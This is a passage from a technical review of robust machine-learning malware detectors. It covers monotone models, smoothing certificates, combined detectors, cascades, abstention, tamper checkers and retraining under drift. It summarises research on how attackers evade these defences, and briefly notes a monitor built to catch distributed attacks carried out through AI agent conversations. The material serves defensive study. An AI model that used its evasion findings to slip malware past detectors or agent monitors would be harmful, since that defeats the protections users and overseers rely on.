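Herzog and colleagues also made monotone versions of three older kinds of detector.

| Detector | Clean F1, ordinary (%) | Clean F1, monotone (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets and its unconstrained version | 48.1 | 38.4 | 9.7 |
| Drebin (weighted sum) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 6.9 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 38.1 | 23.9 | 14.2 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 24.4 |

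None of the five attackers got malware past a monotone version. The fully informed attacker succeeded 96.5% of the time against the unconstrained version of MalSets and 100% against the other three ordinary detectors.

The researchers say that MalSets gives up the least performance for robustness of these four detectors, which is true as a proportion of F1 (20%, compared with 23% for Drebin), although Drebin lost fewer points. MalSets's main advantage is that it started from a much better detector, and it finished 14.5 points above the best of the older monotone detectors. Its clean F1 is about the same as an ordinary random forest's (38.3%), so it is a reasonable choice even for a team that expects few attacks. Without attacks, its unconstrained version and two ordinary neural networks, TIF (39.6%) and DRMD (43.6%), did better.

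The constraint also helped against weaker attackers. When attackers altered all the malware that the unconstrained version had caught, that version's F1 fell from 48.1% to 29.2% against the random attacker and to 2.3% against the fully informed one. Even the least effective attack lowered it to 36.0%, slightly below MalSets's constant 38.4%. These figures assume that attacked apps stay out of the training data, and the gap narrows considerably when they are included.

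### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only to malware that the detector catches before any alteration, and MalSets misses a lot. An F1 of 38.4% could mean, for example, that a detector catches 38.4% of malicious apps and that 38.4% of its alerts are correct. In a test where 10% of apps are malicious, that implies a false-positive rate of about 7%. With those rates, the team with 1,000 malicious files in 100,000 would get nearly 6,800 false alarms a month, and only about 5% of its alerts would be correct. The ordinary detectors in this test have the same problem, since even the best had an F1 below 50%.

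The guarantee also holds only if the altered app keeps every original string. An attacker who encrypts the malicious code or changes a suspicious network address removes a string, and removing content can lower a monotone detector's score but never raise it.

Research on malicious PDF files shows why it matters that attackers can also remove content. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers (2019)* compares detectors by the share of 3,461 malicious files that provably cannot evade detection through a given kind of change. Monotone detectors had the highest shares for insertions, but detectors trained to resist both insertions and deletions were better at resisting attackers who could make any kind of change.

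A constraint on weights can also fail to make a whole detector monotone. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposes non-negative weights for MalConv, a neural network that reads a Windows program's raw bytes. Herzog and colleagues say the result nearly eliminates evasion. But *Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) cites three later studies in which the network was still vulnerable to appended content. Non-negative weights guarantee a monotone score only if added content can't lower the numbers that the weights multiply. An average, for example, can fall when an attacker adds low values. A team building a monotone detector should therefore check every step from the file to the score, including the feature extractor.

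Monotonicity also doesn't prevent poisoning. Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker could add malicious-looking features to harmless apps that later enter the training data. The detector might then learn to give those features less weight and, while still monotone, score malware that contains them too low.

All of Herzog and colleagues' results come from one collection of Google Play apps. The mathematical guarantee holds for any data, but the loss in clean performance may be quite different on other data. Windows detectors also use features, such as byte proportions, that can fall when an attacker adds content. A designer would have to drop or redefine these features, as Incer and colleagues did, and might lose useful information.

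### Guarantees against small edits of any kind

The guarantee from randomised smoothing covers deletions and replacements as well as additions, but only up to a fixed number of edits. The detector makes many randomly altered copies of a file, classifies each one and takes a vote. A small edit to the original file changes few of the copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, make the copies by deleting bytes at random. Suppose the method deletes each byte with probability p, and an attacker replaces r bytes. The probability that a copy loses all r of the replaced bytes is pʳ, and such a copy looks just like one made from the original file. At most, then, a share 1 − pʳ of the votes can change. If a share μ of the copies of the original file vote "malicious", and the detector needs a share ν to flag the file, the verdict is safe as long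 as

μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ν

Solving for r gives the largest number of edits that the guarantee covers:

r = log(1 + ν − μ) ÷ log p, rounded down

For example, if p is 99.5%, 99% of the copies vote "malicious" and the detector needs half the votes, r is 134 bytes. If the method deleted only 90% of the bytes, r would be 6 bytes. The detector therefore has to work from small remnants of each file, so the designers train it on such remnants.

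Nobody can classify every possible copy, so the detector estimates μ from a sample, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv and reported a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that for 91% of test files, the verdict was correct and the guarantee covered any 128 insertions, deletions or replacements. Each certificate took on the order of 1,000 runs of the model. The method can also count edits to whole machine instructions instead of single bytes, which is useful against attackers who change code one instruction at a time.

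A related method splits a file into chunks, classifies each one separately, and takes a majority vote. If it labels nine chunks malicious and three harmless, an attacker who changes two chunks can at most reduce the majority to seven against five. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing (2024)* uses this idea to guarantee resistance to limited replacements and insertions. The limit is necessary because, if the chunks have a fixed size, an attacker who can append unlimited content can add enough harmless chunks to outnumber the malicious ones.

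In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to features extracted from Windows programs. They divide 2,381 features into groups of about 50, then make 50 copies of each program's feature list. In each copy they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add noise to some of the remaining features. The certificate's limit applies to changes in the feature list, so it doesn't directly show how much of the program an attacker can change. The kind of attack they have in mind, a tool that rewrites the program's code, might change many features at once.

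Researchers disagree about whether limits on the size of an edit make sense for malware. Gimenez and colleagues argue that they are unrealistic, because nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program and an attacker can change many of them without making the program less useful. Huang and colleagues reply in effect that many attacks make small edits one after another, so the number of edits is a reasonable measure of the attacker's effort. That is plausible for attacks that search byte by byte, but much less so for attacks that copy in a large block of harmless content.

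Evidence from large attacks is discouraging for smoothing. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows detectors, including smoothed versions of four neural networks, using attacks that ranged from small changes to the insertion of megabytes of data. It scored robustness from 0 to 1 according to how much altered malware a detector still caught as the changes grew. The most robust of the four networks, BBDnn, scored 0.79 without smoothing and between 0.45 and 0.62 with it. Smoothing also made MalConv less robust, but it mostly helped the two weakest networks.

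These comparisons are not quite fair. The smoothed detectors were too slow to attack directly, so the researchers tested them only on malware altered to evade other detectors, which should have made the test easier. The smoothed detectors also used a simple majority vote, while the researchers set the other detectors' thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate. Speed is a clearer disadvantage. The timing scores imply that random deletion increased BBDnn's time per file from about 0.02 seconds to about 3 seconds on an ordinary processor. The best detector overall was an ordinary set of decision trees using EMBER features, which scored 0.80 for robustness without any guarantee. Ponte and colleagues did not test monotone detectors.

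The choice between the two guarantees depends mainly on what attackers are likely to do. If they pad malware with code from harmless programs, a monotone detector's guarantee covers any amount of padding and needs only one run per file, while a smoothed detector's guarantee may cover only a few hundred bytes. If they change a few bytes of a suspicious string, the smoothed detector's guarantee may cover the edit, but the monotone detector's doesn't. Neither guarantee covers packing, because it rewrites most of a file's bytes and hides many of its original features.

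## Combining detectors, abstaining and raising attack alarms

A team that can't decide between detectors A and B can run both on every file. The extra computing time is usually small for detectors that read files without running them. The difficulty is deciding what to do when only one of them flags a file.

### Either flags or both flag

If the team acts on every file that at least one detector flags, the pair always catches at least as many malicious files as the better detector alone. When nobody alters files, A alone catches 950 of the month's 1,000 malicious files, so the pair catches at least 950. When attackers alter all 1,000, B alone catches 800, so the pair catches at least 800.

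The drawback is more false alarms. A and B each raise 99 a month, so together they raise 198 minus the number of harmless files that both flag. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) uses the same subtraction for combined tests in mammography. Detectors trained on the same files and features probably share many false alarms, which keeps the total down, but they probably also miss many of the same malicious files.

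The team could instead act only on files that both detectors flag. The table shows what each rule could catch, depending on how much the detectors' verdicts overlap.

| Rule | Malicious files caught, none altered | Malicious files caught, all altered | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 950 | 100 | 99 |
| B alone | 800 | 800 | 99 |
| Either flags | 950 to 1,000 | 800 to 900 | 99 to 198 |
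| Both flag | 750 to 800 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 99 |

Requiring two detectors to agree before flagging an input reduces false alarms but protects poorly against evasion, because an attacker needs to evade only one of them.

With three or more detectors, the team can also take a majority vote. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, tried this with a neural network, a random forest and ssdeep, a tool that compares chunks of a file with chunks of known files. Malware altered to evade one of the three was generally poor at evading the other two, so a majority vote stopped much of it. But the attacker targeted only one detector at a time. An attacker who knew about the vote would try to evade two at once, and ssdeep would be an easy first target, since small changes spread through a file defeat it almost every time. Salman and colleagues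 argue that evading several detectors takes larger changes, which are themselves recognisable. They trained a model that could recognise files altered by one tool, but an attacker could use a different tool.

A team can also add a specialized detector to the one it already has. *Phantomware* (2026) describes EXE-scanner, which is trained only on altered malware and designed to run in a chain with existing detectors. Its designers tested it on the same attacks that produced its training data, so its value against other attacks is unknown. A monotone detector is a safer addition against attackers who only add content, because its guarantee also holds for the pair if the pair flags every file that either detector flags. Microsoft gets this advantage by running monotone models beside its ordinary ones.

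### The same false-alarm budget

The either-flags rule looks better than A or B partly because it may raise twice as many false alarms. A alone would also catch more if the team lowered its threshold until it raised 198 false alarms a month. A fair comparison allows every option the same number of false alarms, about 99 a month for this team.

To stay within that budget, the team could raise both thresholds until each detector has a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Suppose that A then catches 92% of unaltered malware and B catches 74% of malware, altered or not. The pair would catch at least 920 malicious files when none are altered and at least 740 when all are, with at most 99 false alarms. Many teams would like this compromise. Compared with A alone, the pair would miss at most 30 more malicious files in a month without an attack and catch at least 640 more under attack. The pair would be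 much less attractive if B's detection rate fell to 50% at the stricter threshold, so the team has to measure how steeply each detector's detection rate falls as its threshold rises.

If the team can't change the thresholds, it faces the original choice again because of the budget. Engineers who combine verdicts from several sensors have the same problem. *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) states the standard solution, which is to fix the overall false-alarm rate and then act first on the combinations of verdicts most typical of a real event. Files that both detectors flag come first. The next table shows the files that only one detector flags, assuming the detectors err independently.

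| Flagged by | Malicious, none altered | Malicious, all altered | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 190 | 20 | about 99 |
| B only | 40 | 720 | about 99 |

The budget has room for only one of these groups. The team should act on the files that only A flags if there is no attacker, and on the files that only B flags if there is one, which amounts to using A in the first case and B in the second.

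### Averaging the scores

Yes-or-no verdicts discard information about how sure each detector is. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) cites several studies in which combining scores worked better than combining verdicts, at a higher communication cost. For an ordinary (standard) model and a robust one, the simplest combination is a weighted average:

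mixed score = (1 − α) × standard score + α × robust score

Here each score is a model's probability that the file is malicious, and α is the weight on the robust model. With α = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, if an attacker lowers the standard model's score to 0 but the robust model's score is still 0.9, the mixed score is 0.54 and the detector flags the file. If the robust model narrowly misses an unaltered malicious file with a score of 0.4, but the standard model's score is 0.95, the mixed score is 0.62 and the detector flags that file too.

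Both examples rely on the robust model being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in many robust image classifiers, even under attack. Standard classifiers under attack are often very confident in wrong answers. The method therefore adjusts the robust model's scores to widen the gap between its more and less confident answers, then averages its probabilities with the standard model's. On a standard set of photographs in 100 categories, the mixture was 7.86 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images than the best single robust model, and only 0.87 points less accurate under attacks designed for the mixture. Plain averaging can reduce robustness more. In *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023), it halved the robust model's errors on unaltered images but kept only 80%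 of its accuracy under attack.

These results may not carry over to malware detection, where thresholds are often strict. If an attacker can push the standard model's score to 0, the mixed score can't exceed α. An image classifier that picks the more likely of two classes therefore needs an α of at least one half to be robust at all. A malware detector with a threshold of 0.9 would need an α of at least 0.9, which leaves the standard model little influence. Averaging can also undo a monotone detector's guarantee, since added content can lower the other model's score and therefore the average.

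### Cascades

Many commercial products run their detectors in sequence. A fast first stage classifies the easy files and passes the rest to slower, more compute-intensive analysis. This makes it practical to run some files in an isolated environment and watch what they do, which takes seconds per file instead of a fraction of a second.

A stage can flag a file immediately if its score is above an upper limit, or accept it as harmless if its score is below a lower limit. The upper limit doesn't help an attacker, but the lower one does, because an attacker who can get a file's first score below it avoids the behavioural analysis, however good that analysis is. Raising the lower limit makes this easier.

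Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, measured this effect on a three-stage detector that they built to resemble commercial ones:

1. Signatures flag known malware, and a list of known Windows files clears harmless ones. The researchers kept 236 signatures, after discarding every signature that raised a false alarm on the training data.
2. A set of decision trees scores the remaining files from their contents.
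3. A neural network reads a report of what the file does in an emulator, a program that imitates Windows.

In the standard version, the second stage can flag files but can't clear them, so every file it doesn't flag goes to the emulator. The other three versions clear a file if its second-stage score is at or below a limit δ, flag it if the score is at least 1 − δ, and emulate only the files in between. OBV1 uses the same trained models as the standard version. OBV2 saves training time by training the decision trees only on files that the signatures don't settle. OBV3 also trains the neural network only on files with uncertain second-stage scores. The researchers compared 37 systems, which were the standard version and the other three at 12 values of δ from 0.0001 to about 0.037, and set each to a false-positive rate of about 1%.

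On unaltered files, clearing most harmless programs early did little harm to detection. OBV3 with the widest limits still caught about 96% of malware, although its neural network was trained on only 3,373 reports instead of 67,611. Detection generally improved when fewer files reached the emulator, because the behavioural model was less accurate than the decision trees. Clearing files early also saved a lot of time. The standard version took at least 4 seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as most of the others. It also took over 100 hours to train, as did OBV1 and OBV2, mainly because emulating each training file took about 8 seconds.

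The researchers then altered 700 malicious files by adding content from harmless programs or appending bytes. They simulated four attackers. One knew nothing about the system, one knew only its signatures, one knew only its decision trees, and one knew both. An attack counted as successful if any of the attacker's methods got the file through. The standard version was the most robust against almost all attackers, and OBV3 was the least robust. Even the best OBV3 system, with δ at about 0.003, caught less altered malware than the standard version, though the average difference was under 10%. With δ at 0.037, attackers could get many files cleared at the second stage, and the neural network stopped almost none of the remaining files that reached it.

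OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust with δ around 0.003 to 0.005, rather than with the narrowest limits. This may be because narrower limits also stop the decision trees from flagging malware, which leaves more verdicts to the weaker behavioural model.

Signatures turned out to be surprisingly useful. In the standard version, they stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Attacks also slowed the system down even when they failed, because more files needed emulation. Ponte and colleagues turn these results into four guidelines:

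| Situation | Recommended system | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No single constraint dominates | OBV3, δ about 0.003 | Not the best on any measure |
| Little computing power for training or use | OBV3, δ about 0.037 | Attackers can avoid the emulator by evading the second stage |
| Ample computing power for training, little for use | OBV1, δ about 0.003 | Over 100 hours of training |
| Detection and robustness matter more than speed | Standard version | At least 4 seconds per file |

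A team with 100,000 files a month may be able to run the standard version. Nearly all of its files are harmless and would need emulation, which at about 8.4 seconds each would take around 230 hours of computing a month. One machine could do this if users can wait for verdicts. False alarms would be a bigger problem, since a 1% false-positive rate would produce 990 a month instead of 99.

The robustness results are probably also optimistic. The attackers never tried to disguise what a file does when it runs. They prepared their files against the early stages or a substitute, and didn't use the complete system's verdicts to improve them. The study didn't test packing separately.

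### Sending uncertain files to a person

A detector can abstain when a file's score is close to the threshold and leave the decision to an analyst. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) lists other options for such files, including running them in an isolated environment or quarantining them until someone has checked them.

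Measuring a detector that abstains requires a decision about whether abstaining counts as an error. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, use two definitions:

- Nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs that the detector gets wrong or abstains on.
- Adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that the detector gets wrong without abstaining.

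Widening the range of inputs on which a detector abstains provably raises nominal error and lowers adversarial error. This is because abstaining counts as an error on unaltered inputs but not on altered ones, so some correct verdicts on unaltered inputs become errors and some wrong verdicts on altered inputs stop being errors. A detector that abstains on everything has an adversarial error of zero and a nominal error of 100%.

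The theorem assumes that abstaining under attack does no harm, which is true only if someone can examine the files. Suppose detector A abstains on 2,000 harmless files a month, and the team's analysts can examine 400 files a month. Attackers alter all 1,000 malicious files, and without abstaining, A would catch 100 and miss 900. If A abstains on half of those 900, the analysts have 2,450 files to examine. By examining 400 at random, they will find about 73 malicious ones, which raises the total caught from 100 to 173. Detector B would have caught 800 without any analysts.

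The team must also decide what to do with the other 2,050 files. Letting them through would admit about 377 malicious files, while blocking them all would also block nearly 1,700 harmless ones. Attackers can worsen the backlog by sending more files that are hard to classify, whether or not those files do any damage.

Abstention is more useful when the detector can identify its unreliable verdicts. Yumlembam and colleagues trained Windows detectors on one collection of files and tested them on another made up mostly of packed malware. An existing method of rejecting doubtful verdicts wrongly accepted 22.8%. A method that also used disagreement among several neural networks reduced this to 16%. The test shows that abstention can help with unfamiliar files, but it included no attacker trying to make the detector confident in a wrong verdict.

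### Checkers trained against adaptive attackers

A team can also use a checker, which tests each input for signs of tampering. If the detector passes a file but the checker finds it suspicious, the team can abstain and hold the file back, or treat it as malicious. An attacker then has to get past both programs. Tramèr's reduction implies that a checker able to withstand skilled attackers is nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier, and tests on Android malware are consistent with this. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested four detectors with checkers against an attacker who knew both parts. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time with fewer than ten changed features, and every time with twenty. The strongest defence they examined had held fifteen earlier attacks below a 17% success rate, but the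 new attack succeeded 94.6% of the time when it could change any number of features. The attacks altered feature lists instead of apps, so some of these evasions might not be possible in a working app.

The natural remedy is adversarial training for the checker, which leaves the original detector and its verdicts on clean inputs unchanged. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) tried this on images in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. Before the training, most of their checkers failed almost completely against attacks designed to fool both the checker and the model it protects. Afterwards, such attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time, with the checkers allowed to reject 5% of ordinary images. By Tramèr's reduction, results this good would imply a classifier that resists changes half as large about 90% of the time, which is a reason to test the checkers against stronger attacks before trusting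 the results. The final tests used the same attack as the training and one close variant. The attacks also altered the images fairly heavily, and smaller alterations were harder to detect.

A later study, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), found much less protection. The researchers trained a second image classifier to recover the original labels of altered images, and their system rejects an image if the second classifier gives little support to the first one's answer. When attackers could change every pixel slightly, between 51% and 57% of successful attacks on the first classifier also got past the second, compared with 97% to 100% for four simpler checkers. Nearly all of this improvement came from training against adaptive attacks. But when the researchers limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, about 95% got through on two of the three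 image collections. The second classifier had not been trained on that kind of change.

It also rejected about 5% of ordinary images. At that rate, the team would hold back about 5,000 harmless files a month, fifty times the number of detector A's false alarms. When limited to rejecting 1% of ordinary images, the system caught only 22% to 29% of the attacks that changed every pixel slightly. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) proposes using a checker to adjust the weight on the robust model for each input instead of rejecting the input. The checker's mistakes then do less harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who fools it can still shift weight to the less robust model.

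### Switching detectors during an attack

A team might do better by looking for signs of an attack across many files. It could normally use detector A, switch to B when an alarm indicates a campaign, and switch back afterwards.

In *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) argue for responding to attack campaigns as a whole rather than correcting individual verdicts. In normal operation, most of a good detector's uncertain verdicts are still right, so reversing them because they look like attacks does more harm than good. In the researchers' simplified mathematical example, this reduced accuracy from 93% to 79%. During a campaign, mistakes become so common that changing verdicts can help. Their system uses recently labelled files to work out which scores now indicate malware, changes the verdicts accordingly, and restores the original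 rules when the campaign ends.

They tested this on a deliberately weak malware detector, using 4,000 ordinary files and about 1,000 altered ones. Under attack, the detector did roughly as well as guessing, and the repair restored much of its performance. However, the repair needs correct labels, which can take from less than a second to several days to arrive.

Delay can remove much of the benefit of switching. Suppose attackers alter all 1,000 malicious files in a 30-day month, and the alarm sounds after ten days. A catches about 33 of the first 333 files and B about 533 of the other 667, for a total of 567. B would have caught 800 if the team had used it throughout. If the alarm never sounds, the total is 100, and if a false alarm makes the team use B for a whole month without an attack, B catches 800 files instead of A's 950. In general,

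clean detection rate = 95% − 15% × r

attacked detection rate = 10% + 70% × q × (1 − d)

where r is the chance of a false alarm in a quiet month, q is the chance that the alarm sounds during an attack, and d is the share of the attack that is over by then. For simplicity, a false alarm here lasts the whole month. With r at 10%, q at 90% and d at one third, the team would catch 93.5% of malware in quiet months and 52% under attack. Keeping recent files and checking them again with B after an alarm would help, provided that the malware hasn't already done its damage.

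An alarm that doesn't need labels can react sooner. One such alarm counts scores near the threshold, since many attacks stop as soon as a file gets just past it. But an attacker can keep altering the file until its score is well within the harmless range. In the malware test by Echauz and colleagues, none of the altered files had scores near the threshold, so this alarm would have missed the whole campaign.

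Defenders can also look for the repeated attempts that many attacks need. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes monitors that compare each query with the previous 50. They usually caught one kind of attacker on the second query, but missed any who succeeded on the first. An attacker who practises on a copy of the detector may need only one query. Attackers can also spread their work across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor that connects evidence from separate conversations with AI agents. With ten times as many harmless conversations as malicious ones, it caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while flagging 2% to 3% of harmless conversations. With a hundred times as many, it caught 66% of campaigns while flagging 1.5% of harmless conversations. A monitor that checked each conversation separately caught 55% of campaigns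 in that setting.

A team that runs both A and B could also count the files that only B flags. If the detectors make errors independently, this count is about 139 in a month without attacks and 819 when attackers alter all the malware. The team can use the count without labels to help decide in which group of files to accept its limited number of false alarms. But if attackers alter only 50 of the 1,000 malicious files, the count rises to just 173, and drift that affects A more than B could also raise it. An attacker could also raise the count on purpose by sending files that only B flags, and then send unaltered malware once the team has switched to B, which misses more of it.

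## Keeping both kinds of performance as data changes

Any detector a team chooses will get worse if nobody updates it. McFadden and colleagues trained seven kinds of Android detector on apps from 2021. On average, the detectors missed 36% of other malware from 2021, 64% from 2022, 87% from 2023 and 95% from 2024, although the researchers had not altered any of it. Regular updates can prevent much of this decline, but each update produces a new model, which may be easier to evade than the one the team tested.

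### Active learning, month by month

The most common remedy, according to *Trident*, is active learning, or regular retraining on a small batch of newly labelled inputs. Labels are the expensive part. As Li and colleagues explain, an analyst has to take a program apart by hand or run it in an isolated environment and study what it does. The batch therefore has to be small, and the detector's own scores usually determine what goes into it. In the Android experiments, each month has four steps:

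1. The current detector scores every app that arrived that month.
2. The team ranks the apps by how sure the detector is. If p is the probability it gives to an app being malicious, its certainty is the larger of p and 1 − p. An app with a p of 0.55 has a certainty of 0.55, and an app with a p of 0.05 has a certainty of 0.95.
3. Analysts label the 400 apps with the lowest certainty.
4. The team updates the detector with the new labels and uses the new version for the next month's apps.

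*DRMD* (2025), which introduced the DRMD detector, notes that the same ranking can also determine when a detector abstains. Abstaining protects users from those particular inputs, while active learning also improves later verdicts.

The last step can be a cold start, which discards the old model and trains a new one on all the labelled data, or a warm start, which continues training the existing model. A warm start is faster and gives the new labels more influence. Herzog and colleagues found that, for the set models that led to MalSets, training on only the 400 new labels each month gave an F1 3.9 points higher in the validation months than training on all the labels.

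Their collection has about 4,700 apps a month, so 400 labels cover about 9% of them. For the team with 100,000 files a month, 400 labels would cover 0.4%, and the improvement could be much smaller.

### How an update can make a detector worse

Suppose an advertising library becomes popular with developers, and a string from it is in the detector's vocabulary. The string now appears in many harmless apps and little malware, so the next update gives it a negative weight. This improves clean performance, but it also gives attackers another string they can add to malware to lower its score. The previous year's adversarial training may not have covered that string, because adding it didn't lower the score then.

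Active learning can also miss the most effective attacks, because an analyst will probably never see an altered app that the detector labels benign with high confidence.

An update can improve a detector's average clean performance and still make it miss files it used to catch. Suppose a detector catches 950 of 1,000 malicious files before an update and 960 afterwards. The new version might catch 30 of the 50 files that the old one missed but miss 20 that the old one caught. Researchers call these 20 new misses negative flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an update to an image classifier can also raise average robustness while making the model vulnerable to some altered images that it used to classify correctly. Its method reduces the problem by continuing adversarial training under a constraint that penalises such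 losses.

### Five ways to maintain a detector

McFadden and colleagues compared five ways of maintaining their seven Android detectors up to the end of 2024. Two kept the detector fixed, either as first trained or after the 15 rounds of adversarial training described earlier. Two used monthly active learning with 400 labels, starting from either an ordinary or a hardened detector. The fifth, which they call robust active learning, also hardened the detector at every update. The table shows averages over the detectors and two training years. Clean F1 is reported as the area under time. One attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and the other saw only its verdicts.

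| Maintenance | Clean F1 over time (%) | Attack success, full knowledge (%) | Attack success, verdicts only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Adversarial training once, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial training once, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Adversarial training at every update | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Active learning nearly doubled clean F1 but barely made the detectors harder to evade. Adversarial training held attack success to 0.1%, but a hardened detector that nobody updates soon misses most new malware, so attackers have little need to alter their malware. Updating the hardened detectors on ordinary apps restored most of the clean performance, but attack success rose to 19.4%.

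Hardening at every update avoided most of that loss. Each month, the researchers ran one round of adversarial training on newly collected malware and added the resulting altered apps to that month's update. In the advertising-library example, the string would then appear in both harmless apps and altered malware, so it would no longer be strong evidence of harmlessness. The detector would still learn what the newest malware looks like. Clean F1 was 0.8 points lower than with ordinary active learning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method needs no extra labels, but the team has to run an attack every month.

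The attackers in this comparison did not adapt to the updates. Each attack was a trained policy for choosing which code fragment to add next, and the researchers fixed it in the detector's training period and used it unchanged against every later version. The 0.6% therefore shows that monthly hardening keeps blocking an old attack, but not how the detectors would do against someone who trains a new attack after each update. In the researchers' separate test of hardened detectors, a fully informed attack succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% here. The two tests differ in other ways, but the fixed policies probably explain much of the gap.

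*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) shows how much retraining the attack can matter. After a random forest was retrained on altered malware, it caught every altered example. After the attack was retrained against this new version, the forest caught hardly any. The experiment went through this cycle ten times. Retraining the attack took much less time than training it at the start. But a real defender would have to collect enough altered malware before retraining the detector, and that malware could spread in the meantime.

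Attackers in the five-way comparison also had no fragments that the defender lacked. In the earlier test, new fragments had made hardened detectors easy to evade. A team that hardens its detector every month should therefore also collect fragments from recent harmless apps every month. This would probably help, but nobody has measured how much.

### When altered apps enter retraining

In that comparison, the defender made all the altered malware used for training. In practice, real attackers' altered apps can also become training data, because they arrive with other apps and analysts may label them. Herzog and colleagues tested how much a detector can recover by training on these apps. As in the test described earlier, a fully informed attacker's altered apps replace all the original malware in the pool that analysts label from. The attacker either stops altering an app as soon as it gets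 past the detector or continues until it is also unlikely to be selected for labelling.

The next table compares F1 in both variants with clean F1. "Set model" is MalSets without its monotonicity constraint. The second-to-last column shows how often the attacker succeeded when altered apps were left out of retraining. The last column shows how often the attacker who stopped early succeeded when they were included.

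| Detector (%) | Clean F1 | F1, attacker stops early | F1, attacker also avoids labelling | Attack success, kept out | Attack success, included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set model, all strings | 48.1 | 36.7 | 30.3 | 96.5 | 24.5 |
| Set model, 10,000 strings | 42.9 | 33.7 | 31.7 | 97.1 | 19.7 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 32.3 | 34.1 | 100.0 | 26.0 |
| RAMDA | 36.3 | 25.2 | 25.8 | 64.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 17.4 | 17.7 | 100.0 | 55.4 |
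| LightGBM | 38.1 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 100.0 | 80.7 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 100.0 | 79.6 |
| HCC | 38.1 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| TIF | 39.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| Drebin | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A detector's ability to keep up with ordinary change is a poor guide to how well it will learn from attacks. LightGBM, the random forest, HCC and DeepDrebin had clean F1 scores within a point of one another, but under attack DeepDrebin's F1 was about twice that of the others. TIF was designed to cope with drift and had the second-highest clean F1 of the older detectors, yet it recovered almost nothing.

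The best recoveries may have happened because new labels had more influence on those detectors. The set models train on only the latest 400 labels each month, and DRMD on the latest 5,000. If a detector retrains on everything, tens of thousands of apps from 2021 can outweigh a few hundred altered ones. Herzog and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't be the only factor, because a plain weighted sum like Drebin's can't learn that a harmless-looking string means less when certain malicious strings are present.

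MalSets, the monotone detector, had the same F1 throughout, because no added fragment can lower its score. But its advantage over the unconstrained set model depends heavily on whether retraining includes altered apps. When retraining excludes them, MalSets leads by 36 points of F1 under this attack. When retraining includes them and the attacker stops early, the lead shrinks to 1.7 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Without an attacker, the unconstrained model leads by 9.7 points. A team that could count on catching and correctly labelling altered malware would have good reason to choose the unconstrained model.

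That case is weaker when the attacker avoids labelling, because the set model's F1 then drops to 30.3%, 8.1 points below MalSets. Its attack success rate is 24.5% in both variants, so the further drop does not come from more evasion. That rate counts only malware the detector would have caught unaltered, so the model must have missed more of the unaltered malware or raised more false alarms. This is probably because the attacker's apps had replaced the originals in the pool, so keeping them away from analysts also deprived the detector of examples of new malware.

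Avoiding labelling did not always help the attacker, though. DRMD's F1 was 1.8 points higher in that variant, and the success rate of attacks against it fell from 26.0% to 20.7%. Perhaps the more heavily altered apps that still reached analysts were better training examples. However, DRMD's certainty became a much worse guide to which of its verdicts were right when the attacker stopped early. The standard measure of this, where lower is better, rose from 9.4 to 17.7. This matters for any team that uses certainty to decide what analysts should look at.

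### Windows detectors that adapt every month

Li and colleagues did attack each month's new version of a detector, although for only five months and on Windows files. Their detector turns each file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Each month, they trained it on labelled files from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled files from the latest month, then tested it on malware from the month after. Malware changed quickly in this period, and 35% to 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before.

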